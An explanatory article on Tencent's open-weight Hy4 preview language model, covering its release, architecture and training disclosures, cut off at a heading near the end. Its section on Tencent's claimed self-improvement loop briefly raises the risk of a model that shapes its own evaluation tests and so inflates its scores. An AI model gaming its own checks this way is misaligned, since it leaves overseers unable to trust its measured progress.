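# Tencent's Hy4 preview: an open-weight AI model for coding, research and financial analysis

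## What Tencent released and where it came from

Hy4 preview is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It comes from Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat. Tencent (2026) announced it on 28 August 2026, and its developers, the Tencent Hy Team, put it online for anyone to download the same day. It has 770 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than two and a half times as many as Hy3, which Tencent had released less than two months earlier. The preview is an early version of Hy4, and the full version followed on 4 November 2026.

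Tencent built Hy4 preview for office and technical work. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the model card (the page that accompanies the download), lists four main uses. The first is software engineering, including long jobs that involve planning and debugging. The second is office work and analysis, where the model is meant to turn information from many untidy files into documents, spreadsheets, presentations and financial models. The third is game development, starting from a playable prototype, and the fourth is scientific research in fields such as molecular dynamics and pure mathematics. AsiaOne's *Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks* (2026), a news report from the day of the release, highlighted software engineering, research and financial analysis.

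The model handles only text and cannot take in images, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (2026). Tencent published the files on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing AI models, and on the Chinese sites ModelScope, GitCode and CNB. Few people own computers that could run a model this large, so most users reach it through a service. At launch, Tencent offered it in its office-work product WorkBuddy, its programming product CodeBuddy, its chatbot Yuanbao, and ima, which answers questions about a user's collected documents. Programmers could also connect their own software to it through Tencent Cloud's TokenHub or OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models.

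### The basic terms

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine its output. Hy4 preview's weights take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face by Willison's count, or about two bytes per parameter. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights and run it. Willison calls Hy4 preview "open weight", which is more exact than the "open-source" used by Tencent and most of the press, because "open-source" usually implies releasing more, such as the data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch.

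A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is often a word or part of one. Hy4 preview is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the parameters sit in parallel sub-networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. In most older models, every token passes through the whole network. Hy4 preview uses about 49 billion parameters, or 6% of its total, to process each token, and these are called its active parameters. According to IT Brief UK, the reason for this design is that fewer active parameters mean less computation, even when the whole model is very large.

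AsiaOne reported that the model uses about 49 billion parameters "for any given text request", but that figure is for a single token. The next token may go to other experts, so one long answer can draw on far more of the 770 billion. Using only some of the parameters for each token saves computation, but whoever runs the model still has to store all of them because any of them may be needed.

Hy4 preview can take into account about one million tokens of text at once, a limit called its context window. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about 750,000 English words, enough for a large software project or a thick stack of company reports. Even when the text fits, a model may overlook or misread things in the middle of it.

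Much of the work Tencent has in mind calls for an agent, a model that works through a task in steps using tools such as a terminal or a search engine. An agent needs software around it, called a harness, that supplies the prompts and tools and sets limits on time and retries. People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When those are agent tasks, the same model can do better or worse in a different harness, so the score depends on both.

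### Yao Shunyu and the rebuilding of Hunyuan

Hy is short for Hunyuan, the name of Tencent's model family in China. In 2025, few people would have ranked it among the leading Chinese models. *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (Wu and Li, 2026) reports that Tencent had faced criticism for falling behind Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance. Even Tencent's own chatbot, Yuanbao, ran mainly on a model from another company, DeepSeek, until spring 2026.

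Tencent responded by hiring a new leader and starting over. On 17 December 2025 it named Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old former OpenAI researcher, as chief AI scientist. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), Yao reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as chief scientist, and to Lu Shan, who runs the company's engineering group, as head of the new departments for AI infrastructure and large language models. Yao's earlier research was about agents. It includes ReAct (2022), a method in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions such as a search, and SWE-bench (2023), a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Later versions of SWE-bench are among the tests on Hy4 preview's model card.

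Tencent's December reorganisation also created departments for AI data and for data computing, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025). In an internal notice on 20 March 2026, Tencent dissolved the AI Lab it had founded in 2016 and moved some of its staff to Yao's team, as Caixin Global reported in *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). On 24 July, five weeks before Hy4 preview came out, Tencent merged its language-model department with the one that worked on images and video. Wu and Li write that Yao leads the combined department, and that Tian Yonglong, a former OpenAI colleague of Yao's, had joined earlier that month to develop models that handle images as well as text. That timing may partly explain why the preview cannot process images, while the full Hy4 can.

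Meanwhile, Tencent rebuilt the systems it uses for pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to its April announcement of Hy3 preview (Tencent, 2026). In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which is part of the later post-training stage, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Tencent dated the start of this work to February 2026 in the April announcement, but to late January in a later one.

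Tencent says that three principles guided the rebuilding. It wanted to build broad ability rather than strength in a few areas, judge its models by more than the standard benchmarks, and keep costs down by designing each model together with the system that runs it, with business use in mind. Wu and Li report that in July Yao defended the company's late start, calling AI "a long-term game" whose second half was only beginning.

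### From Hy3 preview to the full Hy4

The rebuilt programme produced five models in under seven months.

| Model | Launch (2026) | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | 23 April | 23 April | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
| Hy3 | 6 July | 6 July | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 28 August | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million |
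| Full Hy4 | 4 November | 20 November | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million |
| Hy4 flash | 16 November | 18 November | 224 billion | 12 billion | 1 million |

Tencent launched Hy3 preview on Thursday, 23 April, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent unveils major AI model update under new leadership* (2026) and Tencent's own later account, although Tencent's English announcement is dated 24 April. Caixin Global also reported that Yuanbao would switch from DeepSeek to the new model. Tencent (2026) released the finished Hy3 on 6 July and noted that the team had gone from new foundations to a full release in less than six months.

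Hy4 preview came 53 days after that. Caixin Global's *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026) presented the short interval as a sign that Tencent, which had a reputation for trailing, was speeding up. The new model was also a much bigger step than the update from Hy3 preview to Hy3, which did not change the model's size. Both the total and active parameters more than doubled, and the context window grew about fourfold.

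Tencent (2026) launched the full Hy4 on 4 November. It is the same size as the preview but can interpret images, and it can operate a computer through the screen as well as by typed commands. This time Tencent did not release the weights on launch day. It promised them "in the coming days" and published them on 20 November, TechNode reported in *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

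In between, Tencent launched Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper model for everyday research, slides and spreadsheets. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026) dates the launch to Monday 16 November, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) dates the release of the weights to that Wednesday.

### Preview first, full version later

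Tencent has twice released an unfinished model, watched how it did in use, and released the full version about ten weeks later. The company calls this a "preview-first approach". On the Hy4 preview card, the team writes that "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks" and lists two known faults: the model spends longer than it needs to on complex tasks, and it tends to check its own work too much.

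Tencent bases its argument for the habit on Hy3. According to the model card, which Willison quoted in *tencent/Hy3* (2026), the team gathered feedback on the preview from more than 50 products and then did more post-training with better data. Tencent reported in July that the number of tokens Hy3 preview handled per day had risen twentyfold since its launch, which gave the team plenty of use to learn from. The feedback plausibly helped, but the team combined it with extra training and has not published anything that separates their effects. Hy3 might have improved nearly as much with the extra training alone.

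In its internal evaluations, Tencent found that the full Hy4 produced false statements at a rate of 7.2%, down from 12.95% for the preview. But the overlong reasoning that Tencent had listed as a fault in August was still there in November. When Yao and the team took questions on Reddit on 21 November, a user complained that the full Hy4 sometimes takes too long to answer. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*, the team replied that this was a known issue and that "overthinking" is the hardest behaviour to fix in post-training. The team had trained Hy4 flash to keep its reasoning shorter, but in the full model it had put intelligence ahead of brevity.

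Most scores and reviews of Hy4 preview describe a model that Tencent meant to change, so they may not hold for the full Hy4.

### The models it competes with

At launch, Tencent compared Hy4 preview with two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. GLM-5.3, then less than two weeks old, comes from Z.ai, Zhipu's international brand. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes the model as an update for coding, long tasks and cybersecurity. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up.

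Comparisons also often include DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.8 Max. DeepSeek V4 is from DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose technology Yuanbao used to run on. Qwen3.8 Max is from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group.

These rivals have also released newer models. In the autumn, Tencent compared the full Hy4 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek V4.1 model on financial work, and in mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Some competing models are also larger. Yicai Global noted that models from ByteDance and Moonshot are approaching a trillion parameters, and Tencent's team said on Reddit that it expects its next generation to be significantly larger.

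Tencent acknowledges on the model card that two competitors, DeepSeek and GLM, inspired Hy4 preview's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it.

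## How the model works

Hy4 preview is a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers, changes that list in 78 successive layers, and uses the result to predict the next token. Tencent's model card gives the dimensions of the main parts, which are enough to calculate the headline figures of 770 billion and 49 billion parameters. Published papers explain how most of the parts work. Some details come from the code that runs Hy4 preview in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models.

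### From one token to the next

The model has a vocabulary of 120,832 tokens and stores a vector of 6,144 numbers for each one. When a token appears in the text, the model looks up its vector and passes it to the first layer.

Each layer has two stages. The first, attention, brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds each stage's output to the vector, so the vector is a running total of everything the layers have contributed, called the residual stream. Most models keep one residual stream per token, but Hy4 preview keeps four.

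After layer 78, the model merges the four streams into a single vector and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities. Tencent recommends a temperature of 0.9, which shifts the probabilities slightly towards the highest-scoring tokens. The software adds the new token to the text, and the process repeats.

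### Where the parameters are

In the first layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. In the other 77 layers, 256 routed experts and one shared expert replace it. A small component called the router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs with that of the shared expert, which processes every token. A shared expert is usually meant to hold knowledge useful for all tokens, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

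In every layer, the router makes a new choice of eight experts out of 256, with about 410 trillion possible combinations each time. Training determines which tokens go to which experts. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, and the resulting groups of tokens often don't match any category a person would recognise.

Each expert consists of three matrices. Two of them turn the token's 6,144 numbers into 2,048, and the third turns 2,048 back into 6,144. One expert therefore has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 parameters, or about 37.7 million. The rest of the calculation is short:

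| Part of the model | All parameters | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 77 layers | 257 per layer: 747 billion | 9 per layer: 26 billion |
| Everything else | 23 billion | 23 billion |
| Total | 770 billion | 49 billion |

Subtracting the experts' parameters from Tencent's total leaves 23 billion. Adding those of the nine experts per layer gives 49 billion, which matches Tencent's figure for active parameters.

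About 97% of the model's parameters are therefore in the experts. Of the rest, the vocabulary's vectors take up about 0.7 billion, and the output layer takes up the same amount if it has its own set of vectors. The feed-forward network in the first layer takes up another 0.3 billion. It is 18,432 numbers wide, the same as nine experts combined, so a token gets as much feed-forward computation in the first layer as in the others. Nearly all of the remaining parameters, roughly 21 billion, must be in the attention stages, at about 270 million per layer.

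The model uses 49 billion parameters to process each token, and about half of these vary from token to token. The 26 billion used for every token consist of 2.9 billion in the shared experts and 23 billion outside the experts. The other 23 billion are in the eight routed experts selected in each layer.

### Attention over a million tokens

Each layer of Hy4 preview has 64 attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head has a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The better a key matches the query, the more that token's value contributes to the average.

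In long texts, this takes a lot of memory, because the system has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and a lot of computation, because it has to compare each new query with all those keys. Hy4 preview addresses each problem with a method from DeepSeek.

Hy4 preview saves memory by storing keys and values in compressed form. It uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), in which all heads derive their keys and values from one short shared vector per earlier token. This vector has 512 numbers per layer, plus a small part that encodes the token's position. Tencent's previous design, Hy3 preview, stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers per token and layer. Hy4 preview stores about a quarter as many.

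To save computation, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek introduced this method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small extra component, the "lightning indexer", first gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it is to the current one:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j} \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

Here *t* is the current token, *s* is an earlier one, and *H* is the number of indexer heads. Each head *j* has its own query *q* for the current token, while all heads share one key *k* for the earlier token. The dot product of the query and key is large when they match. ReLU replaces negative dot products with zero, and the weight *w*, which also depends on the current token, sets how much each head counts. Hy4 preview's indexer has 32 heads, and each query and key is a vector of 128 numbers.

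The layer keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention on those alone. Hy4 preview's full context window is 1,048,576 tokens, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, so a token at the end of a full window attends directly to about 0.2% of the tokens before it. The tokens left out can still affect the output, because later tokens can select them and the selected tokens carry information gathered from others in earlier layers. But if the indexer scores an important passage too low, the layer can't attend to it directly.

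DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate full attention. It started with a finished model and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps, so that its scores matched the weights the main attention heads gave to each token. It then switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on 944 billion tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no substantial loss of quality compared with the full-attention version. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher.

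That is good evidence for the method, since DeepSeek changed nothing else in the architecture. But DeepSeek trained its model on sequences of 128,000 tokens. Selection is harder in Hy4 preview because the indexer has to find the same number of tokens in a window eight times as long.

### The gate

Tencent calls its version "Gated DSA" but doesn't define the gate on the model card. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), a paper that combines a gate with DeepSeek's method, describes the usual form:

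$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

*Y* is the result of attention, *X* is the vector that controls the gate, and *W* is a learned matrix. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The gate can therefore keep parts of the result nearly unchanged and shrink others to almost zero.

This is useful because a head's weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Much of the weight then tends to land on the first token, whatever it is. In the experiments *Gated Sparse Attention* cites, adding a gate cut the share of attention going to the first token from 47% to under 5%. It also made training more stable, so the researchers could use larger training steps.

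The vLLM code shows that Hy4 preview's attention also supports "sinks". A sink is a learned term that takes up some of a head's attention weight without adding anything to the result, which is another way to ease the same problem.

### Reusing the indexer's choices

The indexer reduces the computation needed for attention, but it still has to score every earlier token. Doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the indexer's total work, because there are twice as many tokens and about twice as many earlier tokens to score for each.

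Hy4 preview's indexer scores every earlier token, while attention handles at most 2,048 of them. Scoring one token takes 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications. If attention works directly on the compressed vectors, as it does in DeepSeek-V3.2, it needs about 65,536 multiplications per token, or 16 times as many. The indexer would then do more multiplications than attention once the text is longer than 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens.

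When the context window is full, scoring takes about 4.3 billion multiplications per layer for each new token. If all 78 layers did their own scoring, the total would be 335 billion. The 49 billion active parameters require roughly one multiplication each, so the indexers would do nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the rest of the parameters. The difference in running time would be smaller, because the indexers can use less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

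Tencent's remedy is IndexCache, a method developed at Tsinghua University and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the tokens that indexers selected in different layers of a 30-billion-parameter model and found that neighbouring layers shared 70–100% of them. Most of the scoring was therefore redundant. With IndexCache, only some layers keep an indexer. Each of the others reuses the list of tokens from the nearest earlier layer that has one, but still computes its own attention weights for those tokens.

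The savings grow with the length of the text. These are the results on the 30-billion-parameter model when a quarter of the layers kept their indexers:

| Length of the text | Time to read the text | Writing speed for one request |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.57 → 0.45 seconds | 73.5 → 91 tokens per second |
| 60,000 tokens | 3.38 → 2.59 seconds | 67 → 89.5 tokens per second |
| 120,000 tokens | 8.57 → 5.66 seconds | 63 → 88 tokens per second |
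| 200,000 tokens | 19.5 → 10.7 seconds | 58 → 86 tokens per second |

At 200,000 tokens, the model processed its input 1.82 times as fast and generated output 1.48 times as fast. Bai and colleagues expect larger gains on longer texts but did not measure them. Their expectation is plausible because the indexer's share of the work grows with the length of the text.

Quality depended on which layers kept their indexers. When the researchers kept only every fourth indexer in an already trained model, the average score on five long-text benchmarks fell from 50.2 to 43.0. They then chose the layers by a search that, at each step, dropped the indexer whose removal least harmed the model's predictions. With the same number of indexers kept, the layers chosen by the search gave an average of 49.9.

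The researchers also solved the problem by retraining each remaining indexer to match the average attention of all the layers that relied on it. After that, even a model that simply kept every fourth indexer scored 50.6, against 51.0 for a model with all of them. Tencent trained Hy4 preview itself, so it could have used this method, but it doesn't say in the model card whether it did, or how many layers keep an indexer.

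The tested model closest in size to Hy4 preview was GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Keeping only a quarter of its indexers, chosen by search, lowered its average on the long-text benchmarks from 78.4 to 78.0 and made it at least 1.3 times as fast on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

Later work suggests that sharing is safe only in moderation. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) applied IndexCache to DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured the change in its scores on three long-text benchmarks. With a quarter of the indexers left, no score changed by more than chance could explain. With one in 32 left, the score on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, fell by about 30 points, or by about 5 if the remaining indexers had extra training.

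Sharing a list also prevents a layer from selecting tokens that only it needs. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that groups of layers instead share one compressed store of indexer keys, while each layer still does its own scoring. On DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, the tokens selected this way captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the full attention weight than IndexCache's did. The method gives up some of the savings from sharing lists because every layer has to score tokens. It came out in October 2026, after Hy4 preview.

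### Four residual streams

In an ordinary transformer, each stage reads the residual stream and adds its output to it:

$$x' = x + F(x)$$

*F* stands for the attention stage or the feed-forward stage. Each of the 78 layers has both, which makes 156 additions. Each stage adds its output to the same 6,144 numbers with the same weight, so an early stage's contribution can be hard to isolate in later stages.

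Hyper-connections, from the paper *Hyper-Connections* (2024), give the model several streams to write to. The streams start as identical copies of the token's vector and grow apart as the layers write different amounts to each. With four streams, the update for stream *i* is:

$$x_i' = \sum_{j=1}^{4} H_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\,F\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{4} a_j\,x_j\Big)$$

The weights *a* determine how much of each stream the stage reads, and the weights *b* determine how much of its output goes to each stream. The matrix *H* mixes the streams between stages. Since *F* still receives and returns a single vector, the parts of the model that need the most computation stay the same size.

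Each stage multiplies the streams by its own matrix *H*, so even a slight tendency to enlarge them compounds over many layers. In *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with unrestricted hyper-connections and found that the combined matrices could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times. Training became unstable. Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only matrices without negative entries in which every row and every column adds up to one. Such a matrix averages the streams, so it can't amplify them. With four streams, mHC made training 6.7% slower. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that DeepSeek later used mHC in its V4 models.

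Tencent's variant, identity hyper-connections (iHC), removes the mixing altogether. It fixes *H* as the identity matrix, which leaves every stream as it is, and the update becomes:

$$x_i' = x_i + b_i\,F\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{4} a_j\,x_j\Big)$$

The code in vLLM follows this formula, although its comments expand the name as "independent" hyper-connections. For each token and each stage, the model calculates four reading weights and four writing weights from the current contents of the streams. By default, the reading weights lie between 0 and 1 and the writing weights between 0 and 2. At the start of training, the reading weights are close to ¼ and the writing weights close to 1, so each stage reads roughly the average of the four streams and adds nearly its full output to each. The network therefore starts out behaving like an ordinary one with a single stream. The mechanism uses about 31 million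 parameters, or one in 25,000 of the model's total.

DeepSeek's paper shows that mixing helps when nothing else can make the streams differ, but it leaves open how much mixing would add to iHC. Xie and colleagues added the components of hyper-connections one at a time, and the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total improvement in training loss, a measure of prediction error. This seems to count against Tencent's simplification, but they added the matrix first, while the reading and writing weights were still fixed. They never tested learned reading and writing weights without the matrix, which is the combination Tencent uses.

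In *oHC*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Baidu made the missing comparison. They trained four versions of a 3.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in *H*. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the iHC version beat the single-stream model by 3.1 times the difference that a change of random seed makes. Its lead over mHC was 1.3 times that difference, which is too small to count as real. The fourth version, in which *H* rotates the streams without shrinking them, did best, so some kinds of mixing do seem to help.

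In two studies, mHC's mixing did little good, for opposite reasons, which might explain why leaving it out does so little harm. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that the matrices in trained mHC models were close to the identity, which would mean that they hardly mixed the streams. In the mHC model that Guo and colleagues trained, the matrices mixed so strongly that the streams were almost identical by the last layer. The results may differ because that model began training with matrices that average all the streams, while other versions of mHC start with different matrices.

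Tencent apparently found something similar in its own tests. On the model's Hugging Face page, the user gl12b asked in *关于你的deepseek mHC可能不需要"m"* (roughly, "Your DeepSeek mHC may not need the 'm'") why Tencent had chosen iHC when a GLM model from the same period used mHC. The reply, which appears to come from the developers, said that the two had performed about equally well and been about equally stable at several model sizes, and that the team chose iHC because it was "simpler and more lightweight to implement".

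Even with *H* removed, hyper-connections are limited because each stage reads only one blend of the four streams and writes scaled copies of a single output. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each stage into groups, each with its own blend and output. On a 13-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the average score on six benchmarks was 41.3 with one stream, 42.6 with iHC and 44.0 with the grouped version. The improvement from iHC supports Tencent's choice, and the further improvement from grouping suggests that the design could be better still. All these experiments used models a small fraction of Hy4 preview's size.

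### Drafting tokens ahead

A language model normally needs a full pass through all its layers for every token it writes. Much of the time for each pass goes into moving parameters from memory to the processor, which can then handle several tokens in little more time than it needs for one. But the model can't start on the next token until it has generated the current one.

Speculative decoding gets around this by drafting tokens ahead. Hy4 preview has an extra layer, outside the 78, that quickly drafts the next few tokens. The main model then checks the drafts in a single pass. It accepts them in order up to the first one that fails and replaces that one with a token of its own. If they all pass, it adds one more token. With the standard rule for accepting drafts, the text has the same probabilities as it would without drafting, so bad drafts waste time but don't lower the quality.

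Tencent calls the extra part a multi-token prediction (MTP) layer and counts it separately from the main model's 770 billion parameters. The layer has 10 billion parameters, of which each token uses 0.7 billion. A set of 257 experts like those in the main model would account for 9.7 billion, so the layer is evidently built much like one more mixture-of-experts layer. A draft uses about one-seventieth as many active parameters as a pass through the main model.

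Tencent's recommended settings use three drafts per step. How much that helps depends on how often the drafts are right. Suppose that each has an 80% chance of passing, provided that the ones before it passed. The first draft then contributes 0.8 tokens on average, the second 0.8² = 0.64 and the third 0.8³ = 0.51. The main model always supplies one token itself:

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 \approx 2.95 \text{ tokens per step}$$

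The 80% acceptance rate is an assumption for illustration. At 60% the result would be about 2.2 tokens, and at 90% about 3.4. Acceptance tends to be higher for predictable text such as routine code. It also tends to fall from one draft to the next, because later drafts build on earlier guesses.

The speedup is less than 2.95 times because drafting and checking take time too. Checking takes longer than usual in a mixture-of-experts model, because the token already written and the three drafted tokens can each go to different experts. One pass may therefore have to fetch up to 32 routed experts per layer instead of eight.

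### Two reasoning settings

Hy4 preview can write out its reasoning before it answers, which lets it do more computation. Each token gets only one pass through the model's layers, and a hard problem may need more steps than one pass can perform. The model can write intermediate results into the text and use them in later passes.

Users can choose between two reasoning settings. With "high", the default, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, and the serving software returns this reasoning separately from the answer. With "no_think", the model answers directly. Tencent recommends "high" for mathematics, programming and other complex tasks. Both settings use the same weights but change the prompt the model receives.

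Willison found that Hy4 preview's chat template, the short program that assembles the prompt, rejects any value other than these two. Hy3 preview also had a "low" setting, and it answered directly unless the user asked for reasoning. Hy4 preview reasons at length by default, and Tencent admits that it reasons for longer than it needs to. Users who want shorter reasoning can only switch it off.

### What changed from Hy3

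Hy4 preview is larger than Hy3 preview in most dimensions, but the main change in design is in how it handles long texts.

| | Hy3 preview | Hy4 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 78 |
| Length of a token's vector | 4,096 | 6,144 |
| Routed experts per layer | 192 | 256 |
| Experts used per token and layer | 8, plus 1 shared | 8, plus 1 shared |
| Parameters per expert | 18.9 million | 37.7 million |
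| Earlier tokens that a token attends to | All | Up to 2,048 |
| Key and value numbers stored per token and layer | 2,048 | 512, plus position |
| Draft layer | 3.8 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
| Drafts per step in Tencent's example settings | 1 | 3 |
| Reasoning settings | no_think (default), low, high | high (default), no_think |

The same calculation works for Hy4 preview's predecessor, Hy3 preview. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.hy_v3.config*, a settings file for training that model, gives an expert width of 1,536 and, as in Hy4 preview, one shared expert per layer and an ordinary first layer. These settings imply 288 billion parameters in the experts and 7 billion elsewhere. Each token uses about 21 billion of the total, which matches Tencent's figure. The finished Hy3 kept the same number of experts and type of attention, according to vLLM (2026).

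The part of the model that every token uses, outside the experts, therefore grew from about 7 billion to 23 billion parameters. The experts, from which the router chooses, grew slightly more slowly, from 288 billion to 747 billion. With Hy3's attention, a context window four times as long would require much more computation. Every token attends to all earlier ones, so reading a text four times as long would take about 16 times as much attention work.

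Most of the new parts have a published source outside Tencent. The compressed keys and values and the indexer come from DeepSeek. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, helped develop IndexCache, and its GLM-5 used DeepSeek's sparse attention before Tencent did. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next already used gated attention. Hyper-connections date from 2024, and DeepSeek worked out how to train them stably in large models. The step from mHC to iHC also had a precedent, as gl12b pointed out. Tencent's model card cited an article on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu that had already argued for leaving the mixing out.

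## Training, and the model's part in its own development

Tencent has published enough detail about Hy4 preview's architecture for anyone to recalculate the model's size, but it covers the training in only a few paragraphs of the launch announcement and the model card. Those paragraphs describe the company's aims but include few numbers and no experiments that others could repeat, so they are best read as a developer's description of its own product.

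### Scale and data

Tencent says it increased the model's size, context window and training data. The published files confirm the increases in size and context, but Tencent gives no figure for the data. It credits "a substantially larger post-training run" and stronger pre-training for the largest improvement it has measured between two generations of its models.

Outsiders can't tell which of these changes mattered most or how much the new architecture contributed, because Tencent hasn't published results for versions of the model that differ in only one respect.

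Tencent built training data with its own software engineers, game developers, finance analysts and security experts, "around the work they ship". A task of this kind typically includes a request, the files and tools a professional would have, and a way to judge the result. Tencent doesn't say how many such tasks the preview trained on. For the full Hy4, it gives rough finance figures of thousands of specialised workspaces and tens of thousands of tasks, based on fund research, securities analysis and quantitative investment.

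The Chinese technology commentary outlet 字母榜 argues in *Hy4Preview，更“姚顺雨”了* (2026) (roughly, "Hy4 preview is even more 'Yao Shunyu'") that most training data pairs a question with a finished answer and leaves out the work in between, so the model never learns to change course when an intermediate result is bad. That is a good reason to record how professionals work, and Tencent is not the only company doing so. The outlet says Z.ai built training tasks for GLM-5.3 by having an AI system observe engineers at work.

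Tencent also developed the model alongside its products CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, but it hasn't said what the feedback from their users consists of. The feedback could range from recorded sessions to a list of common complaints, which would be useful in very different ways.

The commentator 翔哥, in *Hy4，很好，很腾讯* (roughly, "Hy4: very good, very Tencent", 2026), infers from the benchmark scores that Tencent devoted its post-training to tool use and office work. The gains over Hy3 were large on engineering tasks and much smaller on hard mathematics. The inference fits the products Tencent sells, but the scores alone can't establish it, because hard mathematics may improve less for the same effort.

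### What Tencent has not disclosed

The model card doesn't give the number of training tokens, the sources of the text, the chips Tencent used or the amount of computing power. It links to two papers, *IndexCache* and *DeepSeek-V3.2*, both about methods from other companies. 字母榜 refers to a "technical report" on Hy4 preview, but the statements it attributes to that report match the model card and the launch announcement.

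The missing token count rules out even a rough estimate of the computing power. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. With 49 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²³ operations. Without *D*, it is impossible to say whether Tencent caught up with its rivals by training more efficiently or by spending more. Computing power was evidently scarce: shortly before the launch, Tencent's senior executive vice-president Tang Daosheng said that a serious shortage of it had slowed both model training and product development.

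Tencent doesn't describe its reinforcement learning either. Its Hy3 model card has a section headed "RL Post-training", but the Hy4 preview card doesn't. A description would include the tasks, the rules for scoring attempts and any penalty for long answers, and it might explain why the model reasons too long and checks its work too often. 字母榜 attributes these habits to Tree of Thoughts, a method from Yao's earlier research in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and compares them, but Tencent doesn't mention using it. A simpler explanation is that a model can learn to keep checking, without anyone designing it to, if training rewards correct final answers and penalizes length only lightly.

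### The claim of a self-improvement loop

In the launch announcement, Tencent writes that Hy4 preview contributed to its own development and so established "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". Tencent says the model proposed a change, ran experiments to test it and revised its approach based on the results. The code, logs and feedback then became material for the next round.

Tencent names four areas where the model helped with its own development. One is training methods, which could mean anything from the schedule for adjusting the model's parameters to the rules for rewarding its attempts. Another is data strategy, such as which texts to include and in what proportions. The others are the evaluation framework, the tests that developers use to choose between versions, and low-level operators, the small programs that carry out each calculation on a chip. Tencent gives no example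 of a proposal in any of these areas and doesn't say how many proposals were tried or kept. The only measured result concerns the system that runs the finished model.

The announcement also doesn't specify which version of the model did the work. Hy4 preview couldn't have helped plan its own pre-training, because it didn't exist yet. Either an intermediate version contributed once training was under way, or most of the help came in post-training and in preparing the model for use.

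If a model proposes changes to itself and also shapes the tests used to judge them, its scores can rise without any real improvement. Developers can guard against this with separate tests that the model can't see or alter, but Tencent doesn't say whether it used any.

Tencent also doesn't say what people contributed, though they presumably set the goals, supplied the chips and decided which changes to adopt. Channel Insider's *Tencent Hy4 Challenges Chinese AI Rivals With 770B Parameters* cautions that the claim doesn't mean Hy4 can redesign itself without human oversight.

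### The 31.8% gain in throughput

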